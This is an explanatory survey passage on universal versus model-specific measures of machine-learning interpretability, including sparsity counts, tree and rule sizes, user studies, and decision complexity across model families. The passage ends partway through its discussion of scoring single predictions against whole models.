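# Universal and model-specific measures of interpretability

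## What an interpretability measure is and what makes one universal

An interpretability measure scores a predictive model on how well someone can understand its workings or its predictions. Researchers use these scores to choose between models, to steer training towards simpler models, and to support claims that one kind of model is easier to understand than another. Model-specific measures rely on features of a particular kind of model, such as the number of coefficients in a linear model or leaves in a decision tree. Universal measures apply to any model, so researchers can in principle use them to compare models that have almost no parts in common. It is hard to determine how much a measure loses by being this general.

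A predictive model takes a list of features describing a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction. The prediction is a category in classification (this patient is at high risk) and a number in regression (this apartment will sell for $800,000). A learning algorithm produces the model from training data, which consists of cases with their correct answers. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish the algorithm from the model. The algorithm searches for the function with the smallest average error on the training data, and the model is the function it finds. Most interpretability measures score the model.

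### Families of model

Models with the same form make up a model family. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, its coefficient, and adds up the results. To classify, it compares the sum with a threshold. In a decision tree, each node compares one feature with a value, the outcome decides which branch to follow, and the leaf at the end holds the answer. A rule list is a chain of the form "if this condition holds, answer A; otherwise, if that condition holds, answer B". One can rewrite any tree as a set of rules, one for each leaf.

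Other families are harder to write out. A nearest-neighbour model keeps the training cases themselves and, for a new case, takes the majority vote or average of the k most similar ones. A tree ensemble combines many trees. In a random forest, as Allerbo and Schön (2026) describe it in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, each tree grows from a different random resample of the training data, and the forest averages the trees' answers or takes a vote. A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function such as max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. A large network has an enormous number of weights, few of which correspond to anything a reader could name.

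### Why the measures are indirect

Nobody can measure interpretability directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) treats it as a latent property. Experimenters can influence it only through factors such as the number of features or the visibility of the coefficients, and can observe it only through outcomes such as how closely people guess the model's output or how often they correct its mistakes. Improving one outcome may not improve another. In the paper's experiments, people guessed the output of a small, fully visible model better than that of other versions, but visible coefficients often made them worse at spotting a large error. Anyone who reports a single number for interpretability has therefore chosen an outcome or assumed that the choice doesn't matter.

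Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, distinguish reflective from formative measures. A reflective measure records an effect of interpretability, such as the time readers need to work out a model's output, which presumably increases when a neural network replaces a tree. A formative measure records a cause. Making a tree deeper makes it harder to understand, so its depth can serve as the score. A program can compute formative measures without human participants, but they are proxies for human understanding, and each is valid only if the supposed cause really has the effect.

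For a long time, little evidence supported that assumption. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, quote a complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. They report that this was still true in 2011, and conclude that the question of whether such heuristics match users' understanding remained almost unanswered. User studies have since partly answered it. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, put people into the loop that searches for a good model, instead of optimising a proxy such as sparsity (the use of few parts). The results tended to favour different proxies on different data sets. Lage and colleagues describe these only as trends, but if the pattern holds, no single proxy suits every task, even before anyone compares model families.

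### What there is to understand, and how to test it

Part of the difficulty is that "understanding a model" can mean several things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides transparency, which means that people can grasp how a model works, into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. For decision trees, Lipton distinguished the size of the whole tree from the length of the computation for one prediction, because the number of nodes may grow much faster than the path from root to leaf. A tree in which every path has ten tests can contain 1,023 tests, but a single prediction uses only ten of them. "Reasonable" is imprecise, though Lipton thought that the limits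 of human cognition keep the range within several orders of magnitude. He argued that it is hard to call a whole family of models interpretable, because a linear model with very many features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Decomposability requires each part of a model, meaning each input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive meaning of its own, as when a tree node stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Some models that use anonymous or heavily engineered features fail this requirement, however short they are. The intuitive meaning of a part can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency, so it reflects the choice of features as much as it does flu.

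Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on new datasets. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning, and noted that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

One score will struggle to serve all of these. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, benchmarked interpretable methods on 216 data sets and labelled each method with the sense of transparency it mainly satisfies: decomposability for linear models, simulatability for decision trees and algorithmic transparency for nearest neighbours. If those labels are right, these model families are considered interpretable for different reasons, and a measure of simulatability will give a nearest-neighbour model a low score even though its reputation rests on algorithmic transparency.

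A claim about interpretability in any sense needs evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort this evidence by its distance from real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users perform the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, and the experimenter checks whether they do better, using human-written explanations as a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task so that lay people can take part. They may pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or state how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a formal quantity, such as tree size, without human participants, so improving the model becomes an optimisation problem.

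Doshi-Velez and Kim think functionally-grounded evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the quantity being measured. Nearly every measure that a program can compute from a model is functionally grounded, so its credibility depends mostly on those earlier experiments. Their results do not automatically extend to other kinds of models. An experiment in which people cope better with small trees than with large ones supports tree size as a measure for trees, but it gives no reason to trust a count of units in a network.

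### Applicability and comparability

Lalor and Guo call a method "universal" if it applies to every algorithm and "model-specific" if it applies only to some, typically because it needs an input that the others lack. Their example of a model-specific method is the sparsity of a linear model, for which they cite *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020), a study of the mental effort that different displays of a model demand. Counting non-zero coefficients works only for models that have coefficients, and counting leaves works only for trees. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) used the runtime operation count to track how well people could follow different models. This measure is universal because every model performs arithmetic and logical operations on its input.

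The boundary between universal and model-specific measures is a little blurred, because a general procedure can still depend on the model when it is applied. Lalor and Guo, for example, class the method of Lage and colleagues as universal but add that it requires model-specific proxies.

A more serious ambiguity lies in the word "universal". It may mean that the procedure runs on a model of any family, or that the scores are comparable across families, so that a tree and a network with the same score are equally easy to understand. One can check applicability from the measure's definition, but comparability is an empirical claim. To support it, one would have to show that readers do about equally well on a stated task with models from different families that have equal scores.

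Lalor and Guo score the mental load that an algorithm's operations and conditions place on a reader. They prove that the score exists for any algorithm and any group of users, which is what they call universality. They also prove that a machine can compute it, that it has exactly one value for each pairing of algorithm and user group, and that it never rises when the users have more relevant knowledge. These properties each concern one algorithm at a time, so none of them implies that two different algorithms with equal scores are equally hard to learn, although Lalor and Guo want to use the score to compare algorithms.

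Allerbo and Schön, who observe that machine learning has no standard way to measure complexity across kinds of model, propose a score that can quantify the gap. The score is one minus the average squared similarity between pairs of inputs, where the model determines the similarity. In a tree, two training cases have similarity 1 if they fall into the same leaf and 0 otherwise. In a nearest-neighbour model, the similarity is 1 if one case is among the k nearest to the other. For models with adjustable parameters, such as networks, the calculation compares how the output at each input would change if the parameters changed slightly. Within a family of models, the score behaves as it should. Allerbo and Schön prove that it rises with every split added to a tree and falls as the number of neighbours grows.

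With 100 training cases, a tree with a single test that sends 50 cases to each side scores 1 − 49/99, or about 0.505, because each case shares its leaf with 49 of the 99 others. The formula for nearest neighbours is 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of training cases, so k = 50 gives the same score. The tie makes sense if the score measures flexibility, since both models base each answer on 50 stored cases. It makes no sense if the score measures how easily a person can work out an answer by hand, because the tree takes one comparison, while the nearest-neighbour model takes 100 similarity calculations, a ranking and a tally. Allerbo and Schön present their score as a measure of complexity, so the tie doesn't undermine their proofs, but it does mean that equal scores can't be treated as equal interpretability.

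Bibal and Frénay describe a measure with the opposite defect. Backhaus and Seiffert graded types of model by three generic criteria: whether the model can select features, whether it provides typical examples of each class, and whether its parameters directly encode information about the boundary between classes. A support vector machine, a classifier that draws its boundary using a few stored training cases, meets only the last criterion and gets one point out of three. The grade ranks types of model but can't separate models of the same type, because every support vector machine gets one point whether it stores five cases or five thousand. Bibal and Frénay also report no evidence that readers find two types with one point each equally easy to understand.

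Surveys avoid both defects because a person can say which of two models is more understandable even if the models belong to different families. However, the answers are hard to quantify and depend on how the survey displays each model.

Counting a model's parts is a poor way to compare different types of model, because the parts themselves differ. *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Bibal and Frénay, 2016) uses the number of nodes as an example. Decision trees and neural networks both have nodes, but a tree node is one comparison that a reader can put into words, while a network node is a weighted sum of perhaps hundreds of inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model sparse in features with one sparse in prototypes, the typical examples to which some models liken a new case. Three prototypes can contain much more information than three features, even though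 the count is the same. Billa and colleagues judged that interpretability is not directly comparable across heterogeneous model families, so they counted non-zero coefficients among linear models and nodes among trees, and compared the families mainly on predictive performance.

### Scores and explanations

The term "model-agnostic" often refers to methods that produce no score for a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue for explaining predictions while treating the model as a black box, a function one can query without looking inside. LIME, the method they review, explains a single prediction by querying the model on nearby inputs and fitting a simple model, such as a linear one, to the outputs. The weights of the simple model serve as the explanation.

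*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) gives an example in which a complex model predicts that a person earns less than $50,000, and LIME returns a linear explanation of that one prediction. The explanation gives some insight into the reasons, but it is unclear whether they apply to anyone else. The paper also presents an alternative explanation in the form of a rule. If a person has no education beyond high school, the model will almost always predict the lower income, regardless of the other features. Both outputs are explanations rather than measurements of interpretability. Running LIME on a decision tree and a neural network produces an explanation for each, but doesn't show which model is easier to understand.

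In Burkart and Huber's formal terms, an explanation method maps a model and some data to a member of the set of possible explanations. An interpretability measure maps a model, perhaps together with some data and a readership, to a position on a scale. Surrogate methods like LIME also involve a number, fidelity, but it measures how well the simple model reproduces the black box's answers, not how interpretable the black box is. High fidelity at one input means that a simple model fits well near that input, and the black box may still be very complex everywhere else.

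### One function in three forms

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form rather than of the particular values of its parameters or outputs. This suggests testing a measure by holding a model's function fixed and varying its form. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a similar test with people, giving different groups different presentations of models whose predictions were identical on every apartment in the experiment. The majority example applies the test to three models small enough to check by hand.

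There are three binary features, x1, x2 and x3, and the correct output is 1 when at least two of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The linear rule outputs 1 when x1 + x2 + x3 > 1.5. Its three coefficients all equal 1.

The tree tests x1 and then, on either branch, x2. If x1 and x2 agree, they form a majority and the tree stops. If they differ, the tree tests x3, which determines the majority. The tree has five test nodes (one for x1, two for x2 and two for x3) and six leaves.

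The network has two hidden units, that is, units between the input and the output. They compute

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 1)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2)

and the network outputs h1 − h2. When the sum is 0 or 1, both units are at zero. When it is 2, only h1 is active, with the value 1. When it is 3, h1 rises to 2, and h2 takes away the surplus.

| x1, x2, x3 | Sum | Linear rule | Tree: tests on the path | Tree: answer | h1 | h2 | Network |
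|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | x1, x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | x1, x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | x1, x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | x1, x2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

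The three models agree on all eight inputs that binary features allow. They can disagree on other inputs. With every feature at 0.5, for example, the network would output 0.5 and the linear rule 0. On the eight inputs, a measure that depends only on inputs and outputs must give all three models the same score, so if another measure separates them, the difference must come from their form. The network in this example is simpler than a trained one would normally be. Its weights are hand-picked whole numbers, whereas training would normally produce decimal weights and perhaps leave more units than the task needs.

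## Counting the parts of one kind of model

Most model-specific measures count parts. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual ones: non-zero coefficients for linear models, splits for decision trees, and depth for rule lists. Within one model family, a learning algorithm can include the count in the quantity it minimises, so that it searches for a simple model. The count also distinguishes close variants, such as a nine-leaf tree and the same tree with one branch pruned, which a general verdict like "trees are interpretable" can't do.

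### Coefficients

For a linear model with coefficients w1, ..., wp, the standard measure of sparsity is the L0 norm:

‖w‖₀ = the number of coefficients wj that are not zero

The threshold or intercept normally doesn't count. The linear rule in the majority example scores 3, and a lower score is better.

Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, put this count directly into training. In its simplest form, their method chooses the coefficients that minimise

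error rate on the training data + C × ‖w‖₀

The constant C is the training accuracy that the practitioner will give up to remove one term. With 1,000 training cases and C = 0.01, an extra feature is worth adding only if it reduces the number of errors by more than ten. The useful range of C is known in advance. With N cases and P features, any C below 1/(NP) yields the most accurate model, because the total penalty for P terms is less than the penalty for one error. Any C above 1 − 1/N yields the sparsest model.

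Exact minimisation is hard because the count jumps from one whole number to the next, which leaves the algorithm no slope to follow. Thirty features already have more than a billion possible subsets. Most software therefore substitutes the L1 norm:

‖w‖₁ = |w1| + |w2| + ... + |wp|

This sum is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so if the error term is also convex, an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the minimum. The best-known method of this kind is the lasso, whose penalty produces sparsity as a by-product by driving some coefficients to exactly zero.

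In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2014) point out that substituting the L1 penalty for L0 is guaranteed to give the same sparse solution only under very restrictive conditions, which rarely hold in practice. L1 also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. Their method, SLIM, uses the L0 penalty directly. On six public data sets, they compared it with every model that the lasso produces as its penalty varies. SLIM offered better combinations of accuracy and sparsity on five and roughly tied on the sixth. SLIM's inventors ran this test themselves, and each SLIM model could take up to an hour to train.

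L1 is a poor measure of interpretability, whatever its merits in training. Doubling both sides of the majority rule gives 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 > 3, which makes the same predictions with the same three terms, yet the L1 norm rises from 3 to 6. Recording a height in centimetres instead of metres divides its coefficient by 100 but makes the model no easier to understand. L0 doesn't change in either case. However, L0 needs a convention about what counts as zero, since numerical training often leaves tiny nonzero coefficients. Billa and colleagues treated any coefficient smaller than 0.000001 in absolute value as zero.

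### Small whole numbers

Two linear models with equal L0 can differ a good deal in how easy they are to use. CHADS₂ is a scoring system, a linear model with small integer coefficients, that doctors use to assess stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation. It gives two points for a previous stroke and one point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more. Its L0 norm is 5. A model with the same five features and coefficients such as 0.8137 would have the same L0 norm, but few doctors could add it up at the bedside.

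SLIM handles this with a constraint. The practitioner specifies a set of permitted coefficients, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and the algorithm minimises

error rate + C₀ × ‖w‖₀ + C₁ × ‖w‖₁

over that set. Here the L1 term has a very small weight and serves only to break ties. The rules x1 + x2 > 0 and 2x1 + 2x2 > 0 have the same errors and the same number of terms, and the L1 term selects the one with the smaller coefficients.

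Integer coefficients don't cure the problem in Lipton's flu example, where a coefficient's sign depends on the other features. Bersimas and colleagues give a toy model with the same problem, which predicts a child's age from height and weight, both on a standardised scale:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

Older children are heavier, but the weight coefficient is negative. The model still scores 2 on L0, the same as a model with two sensible coefficients. Ustun and Rudin treat agreement with experts' expectations about coefficient signs as an aspect of interpretability separate from sparsity, and their method can enforce it. They also note a concern that very sparse models oversimplify complicated problems, in which case the lowest count would not be the best.

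### Leaves and paths

A tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives one answer in each. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, writes its function as

f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the region belonging to leaf i, cᵢ is the answer there, and I equals 1 if x lies in the region and 0 otherwise. The number of leaves is therefore the number of terms in the sum. A binary tree with L leaves always has L − 1 tests and 2L − 1 nodes in total, so it makes no difference to a ranking of trees which of these three numbers a study reports.

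Path measures can rank trees differently. Depth is the number of tests on the longest path. Average path length weights each path by how often cases follow it:

average path length = Σ pᵢ · dᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of cases that reach leaf i and dᵢ is the number of tests on the way there. The majority tree has six leaves and a depth of 3. If all eight inputs are equally common, half of them need two tests and half need three, and the average path length is 2.5. If x1 and x2 agree in 90% of cases, it falls to 2.1, although nobody has altered the tree. Average path length is a property of the tree together with a population.

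The choice between these counts depends on what the reader has to do. A balanced tree with eight leaves has a depth of 3, while an eight-leaf chain, where each test either gives an answer or leads to the next test, has a depth of 7 and an average path length of about 4.4 if every leaf is equally common. An auditor who must check every leaf has eight to check in either tree. A nurse who classifies one patient at a time will usually have less work with the balanced tree, unless nearly all the patients leave the chain at the first or second test.

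A tree with no size limit can keep splitting until it reproduces any finite training set, so Räz concludes that only small trees are interpretable. Standard algorithms add whichever split helps most at each step and then prune the tree. Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT) instead searches for a provably optimal tree on binary features, balancing errors against size. Billa and colleagues found that it produced much smaller trees than the standard algorithm, but predictive performance was slightly worse and training took around 100 times as long.

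### Rules and additive terms

Rule-based models have two obvious counts, the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Both depend on how the model is written. Copying out the majority tree leaf by leaf gives six rules with 16 conditions in total. The same function can be written as three rules with two conditions each: answer 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or x1 and x3, or x2 and x3, and otherwise answer 0. A rule count is therefore meaningful only after some effort to find a short version of the model.

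Order also affects how much a reader must keep in mind. In a rule list, the fifth rule applies only when the conditions of the first four are not met, so a reader must consider all five to know when it applies. The rules in a decision set have no order, so a reader can understand each one without the others. Two models with five rules of equal length can therefore differ in how hard they are to read, which is why depth is a common measure for lists.

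Additive models extend linear models by replacing each weighted feature with a curve:

f(x) = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₚ(xₚ)

A reader can plot and study each curve separately, because the effect of changing one feature doesn't depend on the others. The natural count is the number of curves plus any interaction terms, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂). This works well when the curves are of similar difficulty. However, a straight line, a curve with six bends, and an interaction term, which takes a surface to plot, each count as one. Researchers who care about the difference need a second number for the shape of the terms, and then have to decide how to weigh it against the first.

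### What happens when people read larger models

The apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide some evidence that the number of features in a linear model matters to readers. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited online, in five groups. Four groups had a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth group estimated prices without a model. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Those with a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

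People were better at guessing the small visible model's output, which supports L0 as a measure of simulatability. But the experimenters found no significant difference in how closely people's own estimates followed the small visible model and the large hidden one. The experiment compared only two model sizes, so it can't show whether a third coefficient adds as much difficulty for a reader as an eighth.

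Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested rule-based models in more detail in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. They ran six studies of 150 people each, using decision sets about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants worked out the model's answer for a given input, checked a proposed answer, or judged whether a change to the input would change the answer. The experimenters varied the size of the decision set, the number of newly defined concepts in it and the number of times a term recurred.

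People took longer over more complex decision sets, but complexity had no significant link to accuracy. They seem to have compensated by spending more time, at least at the sizes studied. New concepts slowed them down the most, while repeated terms had little consistent effect. For rule-based models, then, these results support using size to predict effort but not error. A count of rules and conditions also misses the factor with the largest effect, because two decision sets with the same counts may define different numbers of new concepts.

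An alternative to testing a count after choosing it is to fit one to people's answers. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) did this for mathematical formulas in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. Their survey asked people to work out the value of a formula for given inputs and to say how the value behaves when one variable changes. From the answers they estimated a linear score:

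score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and logarithms, and the last term penalises placing one directly inside another. A higher score means a more interpretable formula.

Judging by the weights, the type of part matters much more than the number of parts. The sum x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 has size 7 and three operations, so it scores 76.2. The formula sin(log x) has size 3, but it scores at most 70.7 even before the penalty for nesting. Size alone would rank sin(log x) as more interpretable. The first two weights are hard to interpret separately, because every added operation also increases the size. Virgolin and colleagues then used the score in place of size when searching for formulas on 13 problems. At the same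 level of trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, the resulting formulas were as accurate as those found by minimising size, or significantly more accurate.

The fitted score is still specific to formulas. A decision tree has no sines to count, and the survey didn't include any decision trees.

### Three coefficients and three leaves

In their 2014 experiments, Ustun and colleagues put the counts of different model families on a common axis, which they called "model size". It was the number of coefficients in a linear model, leaves in a tree or rules in a rule-based model. For random forests and support vector machines, where they thought the metric didn't reflect interpretability, they used the number of features in the data set. They plotted size against error and reported that SLIM was often on the efficient frontier, meaning that no other method gave a model that was both smaller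 and more accurate.

That result assumes that one coefficient counts as much as one leaf. The comparison between SLIM and the lasso doesn't need this assumption, since both produce linear models, but the comparison with trees does. In an application to violent crime among young people, SLIM used 14 of 108 features, while a tree trained with the same penalties for errors had 93 nodes. SLIM correctly identified 69% of those who went on to commit a violent crime and 44% of those who didn't, while the tree identified 62% and 79%, respectively. The tree was clearly unwieldy, but it is much less obvious how SLIM's 14 terms would compare with a tree of 14 or 20 leaves.

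A count of three means different things for a tree and a linear model. A tree with three leaves has two tests, uses at most two features and can return only three different answers. A reader needs one or two comparisons to classify a case. A linear model with three coefficients uses three features, and even if they are all binary, its sum can take eight different values. The reader has to multiply three times and add the results, but learns from each coefficient how much the sum changes across the whole model when that feature rises by one, whereas a leaf describes only one region.

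Leaves can't be converted to coefficients at a fixed rate, because the ratio changes with the number of features and with the function. In the majority example, three coefficients correspond to six leaves, or two leaves per coefficient. With five binary features, the linear rule needs five coefficients, and a tree that stops as soon as the majority is settled needs 20 leaves. With seven features, the numbers are 7 and 70. Other functions are easier to represent with a tree. A tree with four leaves can answer 1 exactly when x1 and x2 are equal, but no linear rule on those two features can, however precise its coefficients are.

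### Differences of kind and differences of degree

Räz gives a philosophical account of why there is no rate for converting part counts between kinds of model. He considers only one narrow sense of interpretability, understanding the function that a trained model computes, and finds that even in this sense linear models and trees are interpretable in different ways. One understands a linear function through its formula and can work from the part to the whole, because the function responds to a small change in the same way everywhere. One understands a tree through the way it divides up the inputs, working down from the whole partition to the answers in the regions, and knowing how the tree behaves in one region doesn't show how it behaves in the next.

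Nor do the functions themselves have much in common. A small tree generally computes a function that is neither linear nor smooth, and need not even be continuous. According to Räz, the only functions that belong to both families are constants, which give the same answer for every input. (He is discussing models that predict numbers from continuous features. With binary features and a threshold, as in the majority example, the two families overlap more.)

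Räz thinks one can state clearly what a higher or lower degree of interpretability means within a family of models. A linear model becomes less interpretable as it gains features, and a tree as it grows. The degree varies along four dimensions: the number of input features, the size of the model, the non-linearity allowed in single features, and the degree and complexity of interactions between features. Combining these into a single overall degree would require weights, and the four trade off in awkward ways. For example, a small tree with three tests on a path is easy to read, since its interactions are only sequences of yes-or-no questions. It would still count as uninterpretable under a limit of two interacting features, which one might propose because nobody can plot interactions among more than two.

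Räz's best evidence is multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that tries to combine linear models and trees. MARS builds a function out of pieces that stay at zero up to some value of a feature and then rise in a straight line, and it can multiply these pieces together. It therefore adds up terms, as a linear model does, and divides up the inputs, as a tree does. It selects the final model by trading off accuracy against simplicity, using a penalty that adds one part for the number of variables and another for the number of splits. Räz finds no theoretical justification for any particular balance between the two parts, and practitioners choose one because it works. The problem of converting coefficients into leaves therefore also arises within a single method.

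Someone could still estimate a rate empirically by measuring how quickly a particular group of readers completes a particular task with linear models and with trees, then fitting weights to the results, as Virgolin and colleagues did within formulas. It is doubtful that the weights would carry over to other readers. Ustun and Rudin report that field studies often find different types of model to be the most interpretable in different domains, and for different reasons.

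In their January 2026 benchmark, Billa and colleagues compared part counts only within families of models. An earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues was a warning against scoring across families, because its criteria gave decision trees a low rank, which Billa and colleagues call counter-intuitive. Among linear models, the lasso kept fewer non-zero coefficients than ordinary linear regression. A lasso on polynomial terms (powers and products of the features) kept many more and predicted better. Even within one family, the count needs a qualification because, as Billa and colleagues note, a product of two features is harder to read than a single feature. They capped standard decision trees at depth 6, which allows at most 127 nodes, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands.

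These comparisons cover five of the benchmark's sixteen methods. The results give no part count for the other eleven, which include nearest neighbours, additive models and the search for formulas. Billa and colleagues leave a rigorous measure that works for any model to future research. One approach is to count something that every model has. Decision complexity, for example, counts the parameters needed for a single prediction.

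## Counting parameters or operations in any model

*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) proposed counting parameters as a measure of interpretability for any family of models. Slack and colleagues had earlier tested a count of operations in a study of a thousand people. The two counts can rank the same models in opposite orders, and both can change when someone rewrites a model without altering its predictions.

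### Decision complexity

Jo and colleagues wanted to compare small decision trees with forests, nearest-neighbour models and neural networks. They argued that sparsity was unsuitable for this because it behaves differently across model families. The number of features limits the size of a linear model, but a tree can keep growing deeper. They instead proposed decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters a trained classifier needs to make a prediction on a new case. They describe it as an extension of sparsity to all families and as a measure of part of simulatability, since people tend to find a model harder to simulate the more decisions it makes.

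The definition doesn't specify what counts as a parameter, so Jo and colleagues give a rule for each model family. They applied the rules to models trained on three data sets common in fairness research. COMPAS covers 6,172 people in the criminal justice system, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Adult holds 30,162 census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. German holds 1,000 records of people with good or bad credit.

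| Model | What the rule counts | COMPAS | Adult | German | Simulatability rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree, depth 2 | Tests plus leaves | 7 | 7 | 7 | High |
| Full tree, depth 3 | Tests plus leaves | 15 | 15 | 15 | High |
| Logistic regression | Features | 6 | 12 | 20 | Medium-high |
| Standard tree | Tests plus leaves | 779 | 5,101 | 329 | Medium |
| Nearest neighbours | Training cases | 4,629 | 22,621 | 750 | Medium-low |
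| Support vector machine | Stored boundary cases | 3,255 | 10,542 | 454 | Low |
| Neural network | Connections | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 | Low |
| Random forest | Nodes in all 100 trees | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 | Low |

(Logistic regression is a linear model that turns its weighted sum into a probability. Its rule allows one more parameter for a constant term, which these figures leave out. The support vector machine here draws a curved boundary. One with a straight boundary would score the number of features, like any other linear model.)

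The last column gives Jo and colleagues' own judgement of how easily a person could simulate each model. They gave reasons for the ratings but didn't test them on readers. Even so, the mismatch between the ratings and the counts is awkward. On COMPAS and Adult, the neural network has a lower decision complexity than the standard tree, but Jo and colleagues rate it harder to simulate. On COMPAS, the network's decision complexity is also less than a sixth of the nearest-neighbour model's, but they rate the nearest-neighbour model easier to simulate.

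Whether the tree or the network scores lower depends on how many features and cases the data set has. Jo and colleagues gave every network 100 hidden units, so a network's score is 100 times the number of features, plus 100 for the connections to the output, regardless of the number of training cases. A standard tree keeps splitting while it has enough cases in each leaf, so its score tends to rise with the amount of data. The tree scores lower on German, which has many features and few cases, and the network scores lower on Adult, which has fewer features and thirty times as many cases.

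The unit also changes from row to row. A network connection is a single number, a tree test is a feature and a threshold, and a training case in the nearest-neighbour model holds a value for every feature, but each counts as one. With six features, the 4,629 COMPAS cases contain 27,774 feature values, and a reader needs all of them to find the nearest cases. Counting stored numbers in every model family would be consistent, but it would treat a blood pressure reading and an anonymous network weight as equally hard to understand.

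### The price of interpretability

Jo and colleagues introduced the measure alongside FairOCT, a method that searches for the most accurate tree of a given depth that satisfies a fairness constraint. One such constraint, statistical parity, requires the model to give the favourable answer to each group, such as men and women, at nearly the same rate. The user sets the largest gap allowed between these rates, called the disparity. Given enough time, the search finds a provably optimal tree.

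Jo and colleagues used FairOCT to train trees of depth 1, 2 and 3 and compared them with five other fairness methods. Three of these work with almost any kind of model, so they could be combined with all the complex models in the table. Each experiment used five random splits of the data, with 75% for training and the rest for testing. At a given level of disparity, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on the test data than FairOCT's trees. Jo and colleagues call this difference the price of interpretability, and it varied by data set and model. On German, a random forest was an average of 6 points more accurate than the depth-2 trees, while on COMPAS a neural network was about 3 points more accurate than them.

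The average covers only the levels of disparity that both sides reached. FairOCT consistently found trees with almost no disparity, which the other methods rarely did, so at the lowest levels there was often no complex model to compare with.

Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the search rather than from the small size of the trees. Nearly every search for a depth-3 tree reached the three-hour limit before proving that its tree was the best. On Adult, FairOCT also learned from only 2,700 cases because it couldn't handle the full training set, while the complex models had over 22,000. Jo and colleagues think the small sample did little harm, since the resulting trees performed comparably to the other methods.

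The 4.2 points are a difference between two accuracies and provide little information about decision complexity itself. The measure only helps to decide which models count as simple and which as complex, so any other measure that put shallow trees at the simple end would give the same 4.2. There is also no way to convert complexity into accuracy. On COMPAS, the complexity score is 7 for a depth-2 tree, 700 for a network and 59,126 for a forest, but nothing in the experiments suggests that a forest is 84 times as hard to understand as a network.

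### One prediction or the whole model

The rule for trees doesn't fit the definition, which concerns a single prediction. A full tree of depth 3 scores 15 because it has 15 nodes, but each case passes through only three tests and a leaf. Jo and colleagues explain that the number of nodes corresponds to how often a case is routed through the tree, but this is true only of the nodes on that case's path.

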